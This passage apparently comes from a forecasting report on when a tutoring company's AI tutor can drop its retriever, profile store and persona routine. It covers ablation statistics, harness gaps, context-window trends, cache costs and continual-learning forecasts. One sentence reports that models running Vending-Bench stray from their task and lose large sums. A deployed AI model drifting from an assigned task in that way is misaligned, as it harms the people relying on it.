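The company's limit of three failures in 300 lessons corresponds roughly to the middle row. A model in the top row would break character in about 29 of the 300 lessons, well over the limit, even though 199 of every 200 turns were fine. The consistency scores in these studies are far too coarse to distinguish the rows. A prompt-to-line score of 0.99 would still allow one bad line in 100, which is worse than the top row.

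Real breaks are unlikely to be independent. Once the tutor has given one answer away, that answer stays in the transcript and may encourage more. If breaks came in runs of five, an average rate of 0.5% would mean only one new run per 1,000 turns, and the chance of completing 200 turns without a break would be 82%, compared with 37% if breaks were independent. Drift makes short tests too optimistic. If the chance of a break rose steadily from 0.1% to 0.9% over 200 turns, the average would still be about 0.5% and the chance of completing them without a break about 37%. A tester who stopped after 20 turns would measure a rate of 0.14% and predict a 76% chance.

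To show with 95% confidence that breaks occur less than once in 20,000 turns, the company would need about 60,000 turns, or 3,000 lessons, without a break. A model judge could read them all, but it would raise many false alarms. If it wrongly flagged 1% of good replies, it would raise about 60 false alarms in the company's 300 lessons, while a persona that just met the pass mark would have three real breaks. Teachers would have to check every flag and also read a sample of unflagged replies for breaks the judge missed.

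### When the reminder routine can go

The routine that restates Ada's character every 20 turns is the cheapest of the three parts to keep. In *ContextEcho*, one reminder of about 80 tokens, with a short example of the right format, brought nearly all the models back to their usual manner. At $5 per million input tokens, two such reminders would cost less than two cents a lesson, even if the software sent both again with every message. Removing the routine would save very little, and a pupil could learn less with each extra break in character.

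It is less clear how much the routine helps. The reminder in *ContextEcho* restored a default character, but it also raised the scores of models that hadn't drifted, so it may simply make models follow instructions better. Abdulhai and colleagues reminded their models of the assigned role at every step and regenerated replies in which a model lost track of it, yet the characters were still often inconsistent. Those were small models, but the result suggests that a reminder can't guarantee that a model will follow a rule. The company should keep the routine until a model passes the third question without it, but shouldn't assume the routine itself reduces breaks to one in 20,000.

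Forecasting when a model will pass is harder for personas than for long context, where laboratories have reported scores on one test for more than a year. Each persona study covers a single point in time, the studies use different characters, measures and models, and all predate GPT-6 Astra. The increase from eight rounds in 2024 to 102 in 2026 does not show progress, because the researchers chose both lengths and found that personas faded in both. Sorting the 23 models in *ContextEcho* by release date would give a rough time series, but it would mix large models with small ones and measure only the default character. Dated forecasts of persona stability are also scarce.

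If the company ran its own test every six months, it would have about five scores by the end of 2028. It could get a longer series sooner by running the same 300 lessons on older models. Providers still sell some of these, and open ones such as LLaMA2-chat-70B can still be downloaded, though their short context windows would limit them to the lessons that start without history.

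## Testing whether the scaffold still helps

Scores on the three abilities don't settle whether the tutoring company still needs its software. A model might pass the memory test and still teach better with the profile store than without it. The direct test is to run the same tutor with and without each part and compare the results. The difference is the scaffold gap:

scaffold gap = score with the part − score without it

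The model and the tasks have to be the same on both sides. If the gap is positive, the part helps.

### How to run the test

*SkillBuffBench* (2026) tests eleven models in several harnesses, with memory on and off. The benchmark compares harnesses only on the same model, and models only in the same harness, because otherwise a better model could make its harness look good. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) ran seven models in three coding harnesses. Each harness had the highest pass rate on at least one model, but averaged over all seven, no two harnesses differed by more than chance could explain. A gap between harnesses on one model therefore doesn't reliably predict the gap on the next, so the company has to repeat its test whenever a new model comes out.

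The company must also decide what replaces each part it removes. Without the retriever, the model should receive the whole history in its context window. Without the profile store, it should get a plain folder for its own notes, and without the persona routine, it should read the character description once. If the software dropped the old lessons, the test would measure whether those lessons matter, not whether the model needs help finding things in them.

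Next, the company removes one part at a time. An engineer at Anthropic learned why this matters while simplifying a harness that builds whole applications. The harness had three agents: a planner that turned a short request into a specification, a generator that wrote the code, and an evaluator that tried out the result and reported bugs. The engineer first cut the harness back radically, but couldn't match the original results or tell which missing part was responsible.

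Removing one part at a time can still mislead if parts overlap. The retriever and the profile store may both supply the fact that a pupil mixes up numerators and denominators, so the tutor gets worse only when both are removed. Parts can also depend on each other. In *Harness^2* (2026), a harness for coding, web and office tasks averaged 80.8 points. Its score fell by 1.5 points without its added prompts, 5.3 without its skills (stored instructions for particular jobs) and 3.7 without its scripts. These losses total 10.5 points, but the basic harness the researchers started from scored only 8.4 points lower than the full one. The company should therefore also test the tutor with all three parts removed.

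Maintaining part of a scaffold badly can hurt performance more than removing it. The agent in *Living-Harness Is an Interactive-Agent Evolver* (2026) has a memory and a graph of the steps in its work. Its average score fell from 83.09 to 77.34 without the memory and to 79.50 without the graph. The score fell further, to 73.38, when the researchers kept both but replaced the rules for updating them with a generic routine. If the tutor's profile store does badly, the company should check it for outdated exam dates before deciding that a store doesn't help.

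Every run needs a record of its cost and delay as well as its score. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *HarnessMinusMinus*, count the tokens in every paid call, including failed attempts and recoveries, and spread the cost of development over the tasks:

cost per task = development cost / number of tasks + average running cost

Finally, the company should run the complete tutor twice with nothing changed. Language models' answers vary between runs, so the difference between the two results gives an idea of how large a gap chance alone can produce. Someone should also read the transcripts behind any large gap. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, found when comparing scaffolds that its scoring code had rejected some correct answers because they contained extra spaces or line breaks.

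### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

Suppose the tutor passes 80% of lessons with the retriever and would pass 70% without it. If the company tried 50 lessons each way, the test would be too small to detect this drop reliably. About four out of five such tests would find no statistically significant difference.

METR found no significant difference in time horizon when it compared Claude Code with ReAct and Codex with Triframe. Claude Code and Codex are coding products, while ReAct and Triframe are METR's own more general scaffolds. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled human working time, that it completes half the time. METR randomly resampled its results many times to estimate the uncertainty. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of these samples with Claude Opus 4.5, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5% with GPT-5. These percentages estimate which scaffold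 is ahead, but they don't show how large its lead could be. METR concluded only that the choice of scaffold probably doesn't make a huge difference.

To delete a part safely, the company needs a non-inferiority test. It first chooses a margin, the largest loss it would accept, and then deletes the part only if the upper confidence limit on the loss is below that margin. If it chose the margin afterwards, it could pick one that its result happened to satisfy. Jiang and colleagues also fix their permitted loss before they evaluate anything.

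*How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé, 2026) illustrates the difference between the two tests. The study compared four rules for choosing which earlier solution an agent should improve next in machine-learning competitions, including a rule that always starts afresh. No rule was significantly better. The largest gap was 2.71 percentile points (the share of human entries beaten), with a 95% confidence interval from −1.44 to 6.60. Anyone who had set a margin of five points could not yet replace the leading rule with the one that starts afresh.

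If the runs with and without the part are independent and the tutor passes a share p of lessons either way, the number of runs needed in each arm is

runs per arm = (1.645 + 0.842)² × 2p(1 − p) / margin²

The 1.645 limits to 5% the chance of approving the removal of a part when removing it lowers performance by the full margin. The 0.842 gives an 80% chance of approving the removal when it doesn't change performance. With p at 0.8 and a margin of five percentage points, the formula gives 6.18 × 0.32 / 0.0025, or about 790 runs per arm.

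Testing both versions on the same lessons can considerably reduce the number of lessons needed. The share of lessons on which the two versions get different results then replaces the term 2p(1 − p). If that share is 12%, the company needs fewer than half as many lessons.

| Margin | Independent runs per arm | Lessons run both ways, if 12% have different results |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | about 4,950 | about 1,850 |
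| 5 points | about 790 | about 300 |
| 10 points | about 200 | about 75 |

The company's fourth question allows a two-point loss over 300 lessons, which is far too few to prove that the true loss is that small. If the score were a pass rate near 80% and the runs were independent, a model with no true loss would fail the criterion about a quarter of the time, and a model with a true five-point loss would meet it about a fifth of the time. These error rates are acceptable for a forecasting question, because the written rule decides the result, but the company shouldn't delete software based on that result.

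Repeating the test on new models also makes it more likely that a removal will pass by chance. If removing a part always made results worse by the full margin, there would be a 23% chance of at least one pass in five tests. The company should confirm any pass on fresh lessons before it deletes the part.

### Parts that newer models made unnecessary

The best-known example of a scaffold that stopped helping is the context resets Anthropic added for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which cleared the context window and gave a fresh agent a handover note. When Anthropic ran the same harness on Claude Opus 4.5, the model didn't rush to finish as Sonnet 4.5 had, and the resets were "dead weight". Osmani instead dates the change to Opus 4.6, one version later.

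After Opus 4.6 came out, the engineer removed another part of the application-building harness, which had divided the work into sprints that each covered one feature. The generator then worked coherently for more than two hours without sprints. The engineer kept the planner because without it the generator built applications with fewer features. The evaluator wasted money on tasks that Opus 4.6 could already do reliably, but it still caught missing features in harder ones, such as a music program whose record button did nothing.

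This is useful experience but weak evidence. The engineer judged a handful of builds without publishing scores for each version, and changed the sprints and other things together, including when the evaluator ran. The original harness cost more than 20 times as much as a single agent, though the single agent's game didn't respond to the controls.

Brilliantov and colleagues ran a more controlled test. They fixed the model, the hardware and the time limit, then added layers of scaffolding one by one. Letting the model run commands and edit files produced by far the largest gain. Search rules, helper agents and parallel workers brought no significant further improvement. The open model GLM 5.2 won a medal in 62.5% of competitions when it worked in one long session with a few simple tools, compared with 47.1% with the best specialised harness. A smaller model, Gemma 4 31B, did slightly better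 on average with a specialised harness, which fits the idea that scaffolding helps weaker models most.

Removing the scaffolding did not save tokens, however. The single session cost $12.12 a run in model use, compared with $1.95 for one of the specialised harnesses, because the session kept resending its growing history. The difference mattered little to the researchers, since a day's use of the graphics processor cost between $24 and $85. It would matter more to a tutoring company, which has no such hardware bill.

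### Cases where the scaffold made a large difference

Limited context makes scaffolding more valuable. Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, tested two versions of a harness on a coding agent with a window of only 20,480 tokens. The first sent the full conversation in order. The second shortened old tool results as the window filled and intervened when the agent repeated itself or stalled. The second version raised the number of tasks fully solved from 43 to 72 out of 169, and the same settings also helped three other models. Windows that small are now unusual, but a tutor with 1.2 million tokens of history would also overflow a 1-million-token window.

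The largest recent gap comes from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules the player has to discover. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports Astra's scores under two harnesses. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compacts the conversation when it grows long.

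| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

The headline figures, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort settings. At the same setting, the gap between the two harnesses ranges from 36 to 81 points. The better harness was also cheaper, at $17,332 against $26,098 for maximum effort. On games that Astra solved with both harnesses, the better one used 49% fewer tokens and ran about 3.7 times as fast.

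With the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8%. Press coverage often compared Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9% instead. As TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out, Sol's score came from the Standard harness, so that comparison combines the effects of a better model and better software.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains why the software matters so much. The official harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also deleted the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and replacing deletion with compaction raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut its output tokens to a sixth. OpenAI trains its models with their reasoning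 kept, so Sol may have scored lower under the official harness partly because the setting was unfamiliar.

The gap was 25 points for Sol and at least 36 for Astra, a much stronger model. The two figures come from different sets of games, but they are a reason not to assume that gaps shrink steadily. A weak model may be unable to use a part, and a model that scores nearly 100% without the part has almost no room to improve with it. The gap can therefore grow for several model generations before it closes.

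Other harness makers report gains too. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* claims that score for Claude Opus 5, whose official score is 30.16%. The company ran 25 games, the size of the public set, so the two scores probably don't cover the same games.

Most harness effects are smaller. *What Does a Harness Buy?* cites a benchmark on which scores differed by 4.9 points across five harnesses using the same model, and by 16.8 points across twelve models using the same harness. *Mingbird* (2026) cites a comparison on another benchmark, GAIA, in which changing the scaffold moved a single model's score by up to 28 points.

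Providers are still adding parts to their scaffolds. When OpenAI released Astra, it gave Codex notes that carry over from one context window to the next. Astra can also search earlier windows to find an old test result that it never wrote down. The feature was experimental at launch, and OpenAI planned to make it the default within weeks. OpenAI announced no scores comparing performance with and without the notes, so the scaffold gap for the notes is unknown.

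### Three views of where scaffolding is going

In the blog post *Hidden Technical Debt of AI Systems*, leehanchung predicts that almost all harness (scaffold) code "is going to dissolve into the next generation of models". Developers built retrieval systems in 2023 because context windows were small, and fixed workflows in 2024 because models used tools unreliably. Both became a burden once models improved. The author expects plain text files, which models can already use, to replace custom memory systems.

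The abandoned resets and sprints support this view, as do Brilliantov and colleagues' results. Training can also speed up the process. *Harness-Zero* trains a model on the guidance a harness would have given it, then runs the model in a minimal harness. But leehanchung also cites a counterexample. The makers of Letta Code, a harness designed around memory, reported that it scored 59.1% on a benchmark with Claude Opus 4.5, compared with 41.6% for Claude Code. leehanchung also writes that models work best in their own provider's harness because they were trained in it. METR found no sign of that advantage with Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.

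*AI Scaffolding Is Becoming a Commodity* accepts that models absorb some scaffolding but argues that much of the rest moves from users to providers. Providers come to handle general work, such as running commands, compressing old text and retrying failed steps, as a standard product, while each team still supplies its knowledge of the field, quality standards and limits on risk. The tutoring company would rent its memory system but still decide what counts as a good explanation of fractions.

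Recent products fit this description well. The Provider Adapter's two advantages are settings in OpenAI's API, and the Codex notes come with the tool. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) introduces "dreaming", a scheduled process that reviews past sessions, looks for patterns and tidies the stored memories. Customers give up control in exchange for this convenience. If the tutor forgets an exam date, the company may be unable to tell whether the model failed to use it or the provider's software left it out.

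The third view is that much scaffolding will stay whatever models can do. In *To Scaffold or Not to Scaffold*, Komesarook (2026) starts by imagining a model with unlimited context and excellent reasoning. It could check a financial statement of thousands of pages in one pass, but it would still have to wait for people and outside systems to respond, and organisations would still want audit trails, human approval and ways to undo mistakes. Searching for the relevant pages could also remain cheaper than reading the whole document, though Komesarook is less sure of this because the price of running models keeps falling.

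A stronger model can increase the need for software around it. Anthropic's Managed Agents service, for example, keeps passwords and access tokens outside the environment where Claude runs code. Giving Claude an access token with limited powers would mean guessing what it couldn't do with that token, and the guess gets riskier as Claude improves. Software can also make a model cheaper to run. Jiang and colleagues added software to Codex that carries out steps the model has already decided on, without calling the model again. On 98 programming tasks, token use fell by 30% and the pass rate stayed at 90.82%.

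The scaffold gap can test the claim that models absorb scaffolding, but it is nearly useless for judging permissions and records. A log of who read a pupil's data does not improve lessons, so its gap would be zero, but a school might still refuse to use a tutor without the log. For a part that has moved to the provider, the relevant comparison is between the provider's version and the company's own.

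### The tutor's three parts

Suppose a new model's window can hold the tutor's history, and the company sets a margin of five points. The company runs the same 300 simulated lessons in five ways, all set at session 121, and marks each lesson pass or fail. The results below are invented. The costs assume that the pupil sends 20 messages and that cached tokens cost a tenth of the usual $5 per million.

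| Invented results | Lessons passed | Gap in points | Upper limit on the gap | Cost per lesson | Delay before first reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete tutor | 240 of 300 | – | – | $0.60 | 2 seconds |
| Without the retriever | 222 of 300 | 6.0 | 9.5 | $11.00 | 9 seconds |
| Without the profile store | 239 of 300 | 0.3 | 3.1 | $1.10 | 2 seconds |
| Without the persona routine | 234 of 300 | 2.0 | 5.3 | $0.60 | 2 seconds |
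| Without all three | 210 of 300 | 10.0 | 14.1 | $11.50 | 9 seconds |

The company has to keep the retriever. Removing it lowers the score by six points, and even equal scores would not have justified removing it, because sending the whole history costs far more than the company's limit of $2 a lesson.

The profile store can be removed, provided that the model also passes the separate check on changed facts. The upper limit on the loss from removing it is 3.1 points, which is inside the margin. The model's own notes cost more than the profile did, since 120 lessons at 300 tokens each come to 36,000 tokens, but the total is still under $2. The result holds only while the retriever is in place. Removing all three parts lowered the score by 10.0 points, slightly more than 8.3, the sum of the separate losses. That difference could easily be chance, or the retriever could have been finding facts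 that were missing from the notes.

The persona routine is the case where a significance test would lead to the wrong conclusion. The tutor did better with the routine in 21 lessons and better without it in 15, which is far from a significant difference. But the loss from removing the routine could be as large as 5.3 points, just over the five-point margin. If the true loss is two points, the company would need about 820 lessons to show that it is below five.

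Passing the test would not be enough to justify removing the routine. A five-point loss means 15 more failed lessons in 300, and the limit in the company's third question is three lessons in which the tutor breaks character. The company should count those breaks separately and keep the routine until the model meets that limit without it. When the company switches to another model, it has to retest whether it needs even the profile store it deleted, because the new model may take worse notes.

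## Producing a date from trends, costs and judgement

In early December 2026, the deadline for the tutoring company's questions is about 25 months away. The company needs a different forecasting method for each ability. Context windows have a public record going back years, so a forecaster can extend the trend and then check it. Lasting memory may depend on an invention, and past inventions are little help in predicting when the next one will come. Personas have almost no comparable scores from different years.

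### How Epoch AI measured the growth of context windows

In June 2025, Epoch AI collected the advertised context windows of 123 models and kept each model whose window was among the ten longest when it was released. It fitted a straight line to the logarithm of window length against release date and estimated that these windows grew by a factor of 30 per year. It then refitted the line to 1,000 random resamples of its models, which gave a 90% confidence interval of 10 to 50 for that factor.

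The same method gave a growth factor of 3,000 a year for L80, the input length at which a model's accuracy falls to 80%, with an interval from 200 to 20,000. Epoch AI had less than a year of scores, and only a few models had an L80 above 100,000 tokens. It warned that the rate was hard to estimate precisely.

The first result is easy to reproduce because Epoch AI publishes its list of models. A least-squares line through the 38 models it marks as having frontier windows gives growth by a factor of about 26 a year. The line explains 76% of the variation, the same share that Epoch AI reports, so the published factor of 30 is probably rounded.

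Epoch AI's method of choosing models makes the line steeper. The first ten models automatically count among the ten with the longest context windows, so the fit begins with several short ones, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 at 4,000 tokens, although Claude 2 already accepted 100,000 tokens in July 2023. By 2025, only models with very long windows qualified. Part of the apparent growth therefore comes from comparing ordinary models of 2023 with the leaders of 2025.

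Growth had also slowed well before the data ended. A line fitted to only the 13 frontier models released from May 2024 onwards, starting with Gemini 1.5 Flash, gives growth by a factor of 3.4 a year. Without Llama 4 Scout, which has an advertised context length of 10 million tokens, the factor is 1.3. Thirteen models are too few for a reliable rate, but anyone who had split the data this way in June 2025 would have had good reason to doubt the factor of 30.

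### What happened to the trend in 2026

In mid-2025, flagship models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 1 million tokens. If that limit had grown 30-fold a year, it would have reached 30 million by mid-2026, or 10 million at the low end of Epoch AI's interval. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, has a window of 1.05 million tokens. OpenAI reserves 128,000 of those for output, leaving 922,000 for input. The tutor's history would exceed that during the 154th lesson of the year.

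Other companies' flagships have context windows of about the same size. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists 1 million tokens for Claude Fable 5.2, Alibaba's Qwen4-Max and all four Gemini 4 models, and 1.05 million for GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. Even Meta's smallest model, Muse Ember, has a 1-million-token window, according to ETV Bharat's *From Wearable Agent To Heavy Coding* (2026).

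Some context windows have shrunk. In 2024, Google sold Gemini 1.5 Pro with a window of 2 million tokens, twice what Gemini 4 accepts. *Grok 4.20*, from the tracker changelogs-info, lists 2 million tokens for that xAI model in March 2026, while xAI's *grok-4.6* lists 500,000 for a later model.

The amount of text in a token can change too. Morph's *LLM Context Window Comparison (2026)* (2026) notes that Claude models from Opus 4.7 onwards may split the same text into up to 35% more tokens than earlier Claude models do. The tutor's 1.2 million tokens a year could then become 1.62 million, more than the 1.5 million the company allowed for.

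The longest windows now come from start-ups. Refiant has offered 10 million tokens since July 2026, which matches the low end of the trend but is no more than Scout advertised in April 2025. Subquadratic offered 12 million when it launched in May, but its new Savant model has 4 million, as Dotson (2026) reports in *Subquadratic releases Savant AI model to bring low-cost, ultra-long-context reasoning to agents*. A day later, Riley (2026) reported a much larger claim in *0G Labs unveils 0GM-2.0 AI model with 120 times the memory*. If "memory" means the context window and the comparison is with 1 million tokens, the window would be 120 million tokens. As Scout showed, advertising a window that long would not prove that the model can use it.

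The L80 trend was even less suitable for extrapolation. The best L80 in June 2025 was 876,930 tokens. Growing 200-fold in a year would have taken it to 175 million tokens, and growing 3,000-fold would have taken it to 2.6 billion. A model can't use text that it can't accept, so effective length could only grow that fast while it was much shorter than the context window. Astra's score of 96.3% at about 1 million tokens suggests that, for simple retrieval, the two lengths are now nearly equal.

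### What a longer window costs

The KV cache is one reason windows stopped growing. Its size for each token is

bytes per token = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head size × bytes per number

The 2 covers one key and one value. A layer is one of the model's successive processing stages, and each layer keeps several sets of keys and values, called heads. The head size is how many numbers there are in each key or value. Llama 3.1 70B has 80 layers, 8 key-value heads and a head size of 128, and normally uses two bytes per number:

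2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes

The model's cache takes up about 0.33 MB per token, or 328 GB for 1 million tokens. An Nvidia H100 chip with 80 GB of memory could hold less than a quarter of that, and the model's weights need about another 140 GB. At 10 million tokens, one customer's cache would take up 3.3 terabytes.

Newer designs need far less memory. DeepSeek-V3, an open model from late 2024, stores 576 numbers per layer for each token instead of full keys and values. Over 61 layers at two bytes per number, that is 70,272 bytes per token, or 70 GB for 1 million tokens. Its successor, DeepSeek V4, has a window of 1 million tokens, and Hugging Face's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) explains that the model's design is intended to make long contexts efficient. DeepSeek says that at this length the larger V4 model's cache is about a tenth the size of V3.2's, which had nearly the same layout as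 V3's. The larger V4 model would then need roughly 7 GB, almost 50 times less than Llama.

DeepSeek still stopped at 1 million tokens, so cache size explains the stall of 2024 and 2025 better than it explains the context windows of 2026.

As text gets longer, computation grows faster than memory. In ordinary "dense" attention, the model compares every token with every other, so doubling the text quadruples this computation, and going from 1 million tokens to 10 million multiplies it by 100. The company Subquadratic uses sparse attention, which makes only the comparisons that look useful. By its own comparison, sparse attention takes 2.0 petaflops (thousand trillion calculations) per layer at 4 million tokens, while dense attention takes 1,157. Some competitors have also moved away from dense attention.

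A long context window also requires training on long texts. Subquadratic trained an earlier model, SubQ-1.1-Small, on texts of up to 2 million tokens and ran only exploratory tests at 12 million.

### What the tutor would pay

Using a full context window has become much cheaper, even though windows haven't grown. Anthropic has dropped its surcharge for long prompts, and discounts for cached text have increased. A cache read on Claude Fable 5 cost $1.00 per million tokens in June 2026. The price fell to $0.25 with Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* and is $0.20 on Fable 5.2.

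The table shows what it would cost for the tutor to reread 720,000 tokens of history with each of 20 messages at session 121. It assumes the full input price for the first message and the cached price for the other 19. It leaves out the cost of the tutor's replies and any fee for storing the cache.

| Model | Window in tokens | Input per million | Cached input per million | Cost per lesson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
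| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.05 million | $8.00 | $0.40 | $11.23 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1 million | $8.00 | $0.20 | $8.50 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 million | $3.00 | $0.15 | $4.21 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.05 million | $2.00 | $0.10 | $2.81 |
| SubQ Savant | 4 million | $0.10 | $0.01 | $0.21 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash (June price) | 1 million | $0.14 | $0.0028 | $0.14 |

Only the last two meet the company's limit of $2 a lesson. The OpenAI costs could also be too low. For the older GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI doubles input and cache prices on prompts above 272,000 tokens, which would bring the lesson to about $42. OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists GPT-6.2's prices without mentioning a surcharge, so it is unclear whether one still applies. Comparison sites don't resolve this, since Morph wrote in June that OpenAI had no surcharge for long prompts, although GPT-5.4 had launched with one.

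The recent price trend is a poor guide to when the same lesson will cost $2. At Fable 5's prices in June, it would have cost $20.88, so the cost fell by 59% in five months. At that pace, it would reach $2 by about July 2027. But most of the fall came from the cache discount, and a bigger discount would save little more. Even if Anthropic made cached reads free, the first message would still cost $5.76. The cost can reach $2 only if the ordinary input price also falls, from $8 to under $3. That is plausible, because Google and OpenAI already sell slightly weaker models at $3 and $2.

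### Weak demand for more than a million tokens

Laboratories have little reason to build longer context windows if few customers fill the ones they have. Subquadratic's chief executive, Alex Whedon, told Dotson that the companies it works with usually limit themselves to 100,000 to 200,000 tokens, even when a model accepts a million. He released Savant at 4 million tokens partly to let customers get used to that size before the company offers 12 million.

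Whedon sells long windows, so he has no obvious reason to understate demand. His customers may be holding back because long prompts have been expensive and inaccurate, in which case demand would rise as both problems ease. He also says customers' existing applications can improve when given more text. But compaction and note-taking now let models work through far more text than fits in one window. Good scaffolding of this kind can delay the long-context ability that would replace it, because customers become less willing to pay for that ability.

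Epoch AI's essay on very long contexts predicted that their effects would come "very soon" if the trends continued "even at a fraction of this pace". Its argument about what such contexts could do may still hold, but the growth in context length that its prediction relied on has stopped among the leading models.

### A probability for the long-context question

The company needs 1.5 million tokens, only 43% more than GPT-6.2 Astra offers. Growth of 20% a year would reach that by the end of 2028. But context windows stay at a round number until a company changes it, and Google and xAI have both offered 2 million tokens and then gone back to less. The chance of a longer window therefore depends more on whether a company thinks it will sell than on what is technically possible.

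The accuracy the question requires may already exist at shorter lengths. NDTV Profit's *Google Rolls Out Gemini 4 Neon With One Million-Token Context Window* reports that Neon scored 95.2% on GraphWalks at 256,000 to 1 million tokens. If that score is for the harder BFS version, the earlier estimate for the company's test changes a lot. A model with Astra's retrieval and Neon's ability to combine facts would correctly answer about 96 of the single-lesson questions and 95 of the combined ones. With a perfect score on the last group, it would reach 291, above the pass mark of 285. If Neon's score is for the easier Parents version, it adds little, because Claude Mythos 5 had already scored 97.5% on that version.

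Savant's context is long enough, but it may not be accurate enough. Subquadratic reports a score of 92.6 on RULER, an older set of mostly retrieval tasks, at 4 million tokens. Judging from the company's figures for 1 million and 4 million tokens, Savant would take about 16 seconds to begin answering a prompt of 1.5 million tokens, one second over the limit. Delay is a bigger problem for the most capable models at their highest reasoning settings. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (Max) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* reports a delay of 214 seconds before the first word of an answer.

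The company could estimate the probability in two steps. It might put a 75% chance on some general model reading 1.5 million tokens accurately enough by the deadline, since some products can already read that much and others are close to the required accuracy. If that happens, the company might put an 80% chance on such a model also meeting the limits on cost and delay. The result is 0.75 × 0.8, or 60%. Both inputs are judgements, and a forecaster who thinks demand will stay weak could reasonably choose 50% for the first, which would lower the result to 40%.

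### Lasting memory and the hazard rate

If lasting memory needs an invention, the company can't measure how close it is. It can use a hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. With a constant hazard rate and a median waiting time of m years, the chance that the event happens within t years is

P = 1 − 0.5^(t/m)

If the rate is constant, the chance that it still hasn't happened halves every m years. A constant rate is a natural starting point when a year without success gives no clear sign of whether success is nearer.

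People who have thought about the problem disagree about m. Several published forecasts are not yet due.

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, describes a fictional laboratory that updates a model's weights every day from January 2027. The writers have since revised their wider AI timelines, first later and then earlier. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026 that there was a good chance of solving continual learning within a year or two. He also thought models could do most of the valuable work without it.

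Patel himself expects slower progress. In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (2025), he gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn on the job as easily as a human in any office work. That December, he expected laboratories to release something they called continual learning in 2026, but thought the human-level version might take another 5 to 10 years. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, told Patel in October 2025 that fixing the faults of AI agents, including their lack of continual learning, would take about a decade. A month later, Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, estimated that a system that learns as well as a person was 5 to 20 years away.

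| Forecast | Made in | Time left from December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*: a model with daily weight updates | April 2025 | about a month |
| Amodei: good chance of solving continual learning | February 2026 | 2 to 14 months |
| Patel: even odds of learning like a human worker | June 2025 | 5 to 6 years |
| Karpathy: agents' main faults fixed | October 2025 | about 9 years |
| Sutskever: learning as well as a person | November 2025 | 4 to 19 years |

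These forecasts fall into two groups several years apart. The company gives the early group a median of 1.5 years, later than either forecast in it, to allow for delays and for the time between a laboratory result and a product. It gives the later group a median of 6 years, close to Patel's date and earlier than Karpathy's. The early group then implies a 60% chance within two years, and the later group implies 21%. Weighting the two groups equally gives a combined forecast of 40%.

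| Years from now | Fast view | Slow view | Equal mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 11% | 24% |
| 2 | 60% | 21% | 40% |
| 5 | 90% | 44% | 67% |
| 10 | 99% | 69% | 84% |

The company should average the two groups' probabilities rather than their medians. Averaging the probabilities gives a median of about 2.8 years, or September 2029. Averaging the medians gives 3.75 years, which would mean only a 31% chance within two years. That implies moderately slow progress, which neither group expects. The company should also change the weight it gives each group's forecast as time passes without success.

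The hazard rate may rise over time instead of staying constant, because researchers are putting more effort into the problem. If it grew in proportion to time but the medians stayed the same, the fast view would give a 71% chance within two years and the slow view 7%. The mixture would barely change, at 39%. The choice between a constant and a rising rate matters more for shorter deadlines, because the mixture's chance within one year would drop from 24% to 14%.

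One argument against a rising rate is that research goes slowly when each experiment takes a long time. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher quoted by Epoch AI, calls this the strongest case for long timelines. Testing whether a model still benefits in June from what it learned in September could take months, unless researchers find a good way to simulate that period.

The most important disagreement is over whether an invention is necessary at all. Epoch AI suggests that a model could use its idle time to study its recent work and prepare a compact context for later, which is called sleep-time compute. Lasting memory would then be mostly a matter of longer contexts and better notes. But Epoch AI also points to Vending-Bench, a simulated vending-machine business. Models running it sometimes stray from the task and lose large sums well before their context windows are full, so storing the experience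 doesn't guarantee that a model will use it sensibly.

The mixture applies most directly to the twin memory question, which counts only changed weights and memory states inside the architecture, but the match is still loose. Patel and Sutskever were describing learning that rivals a person's, which is much harder than remembering an exam date. On the other hand, their forecasts don't require a product that costs at most $2 a lesson. If the company thinks a technical success by the deadline has an even chance of becoming a product that passes the test, the probability for the twin question is half of 40%, or 20%.

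The main memory question also counts notes in a folder as memory, so a yes doesn't require a new invention. It does require a model that answers 95% of the test questions correctly, which is well above most published memory scores. But those scores come mostly from old or small models, and many new models will come out before the deadline, so the company might put the probability of a yes at 60%. It should record that this number is a judgement and doesn't come from the hazard model.

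### Forecasting personas with almost no data

The persona question at least has a clear target. To pass, a model can break character in at most three of 300 lessons, so its true failure rate has to be around 1%. The company can estimate how long it would take to reach that rate by guessing today's failure rate and how quickly it will fall.

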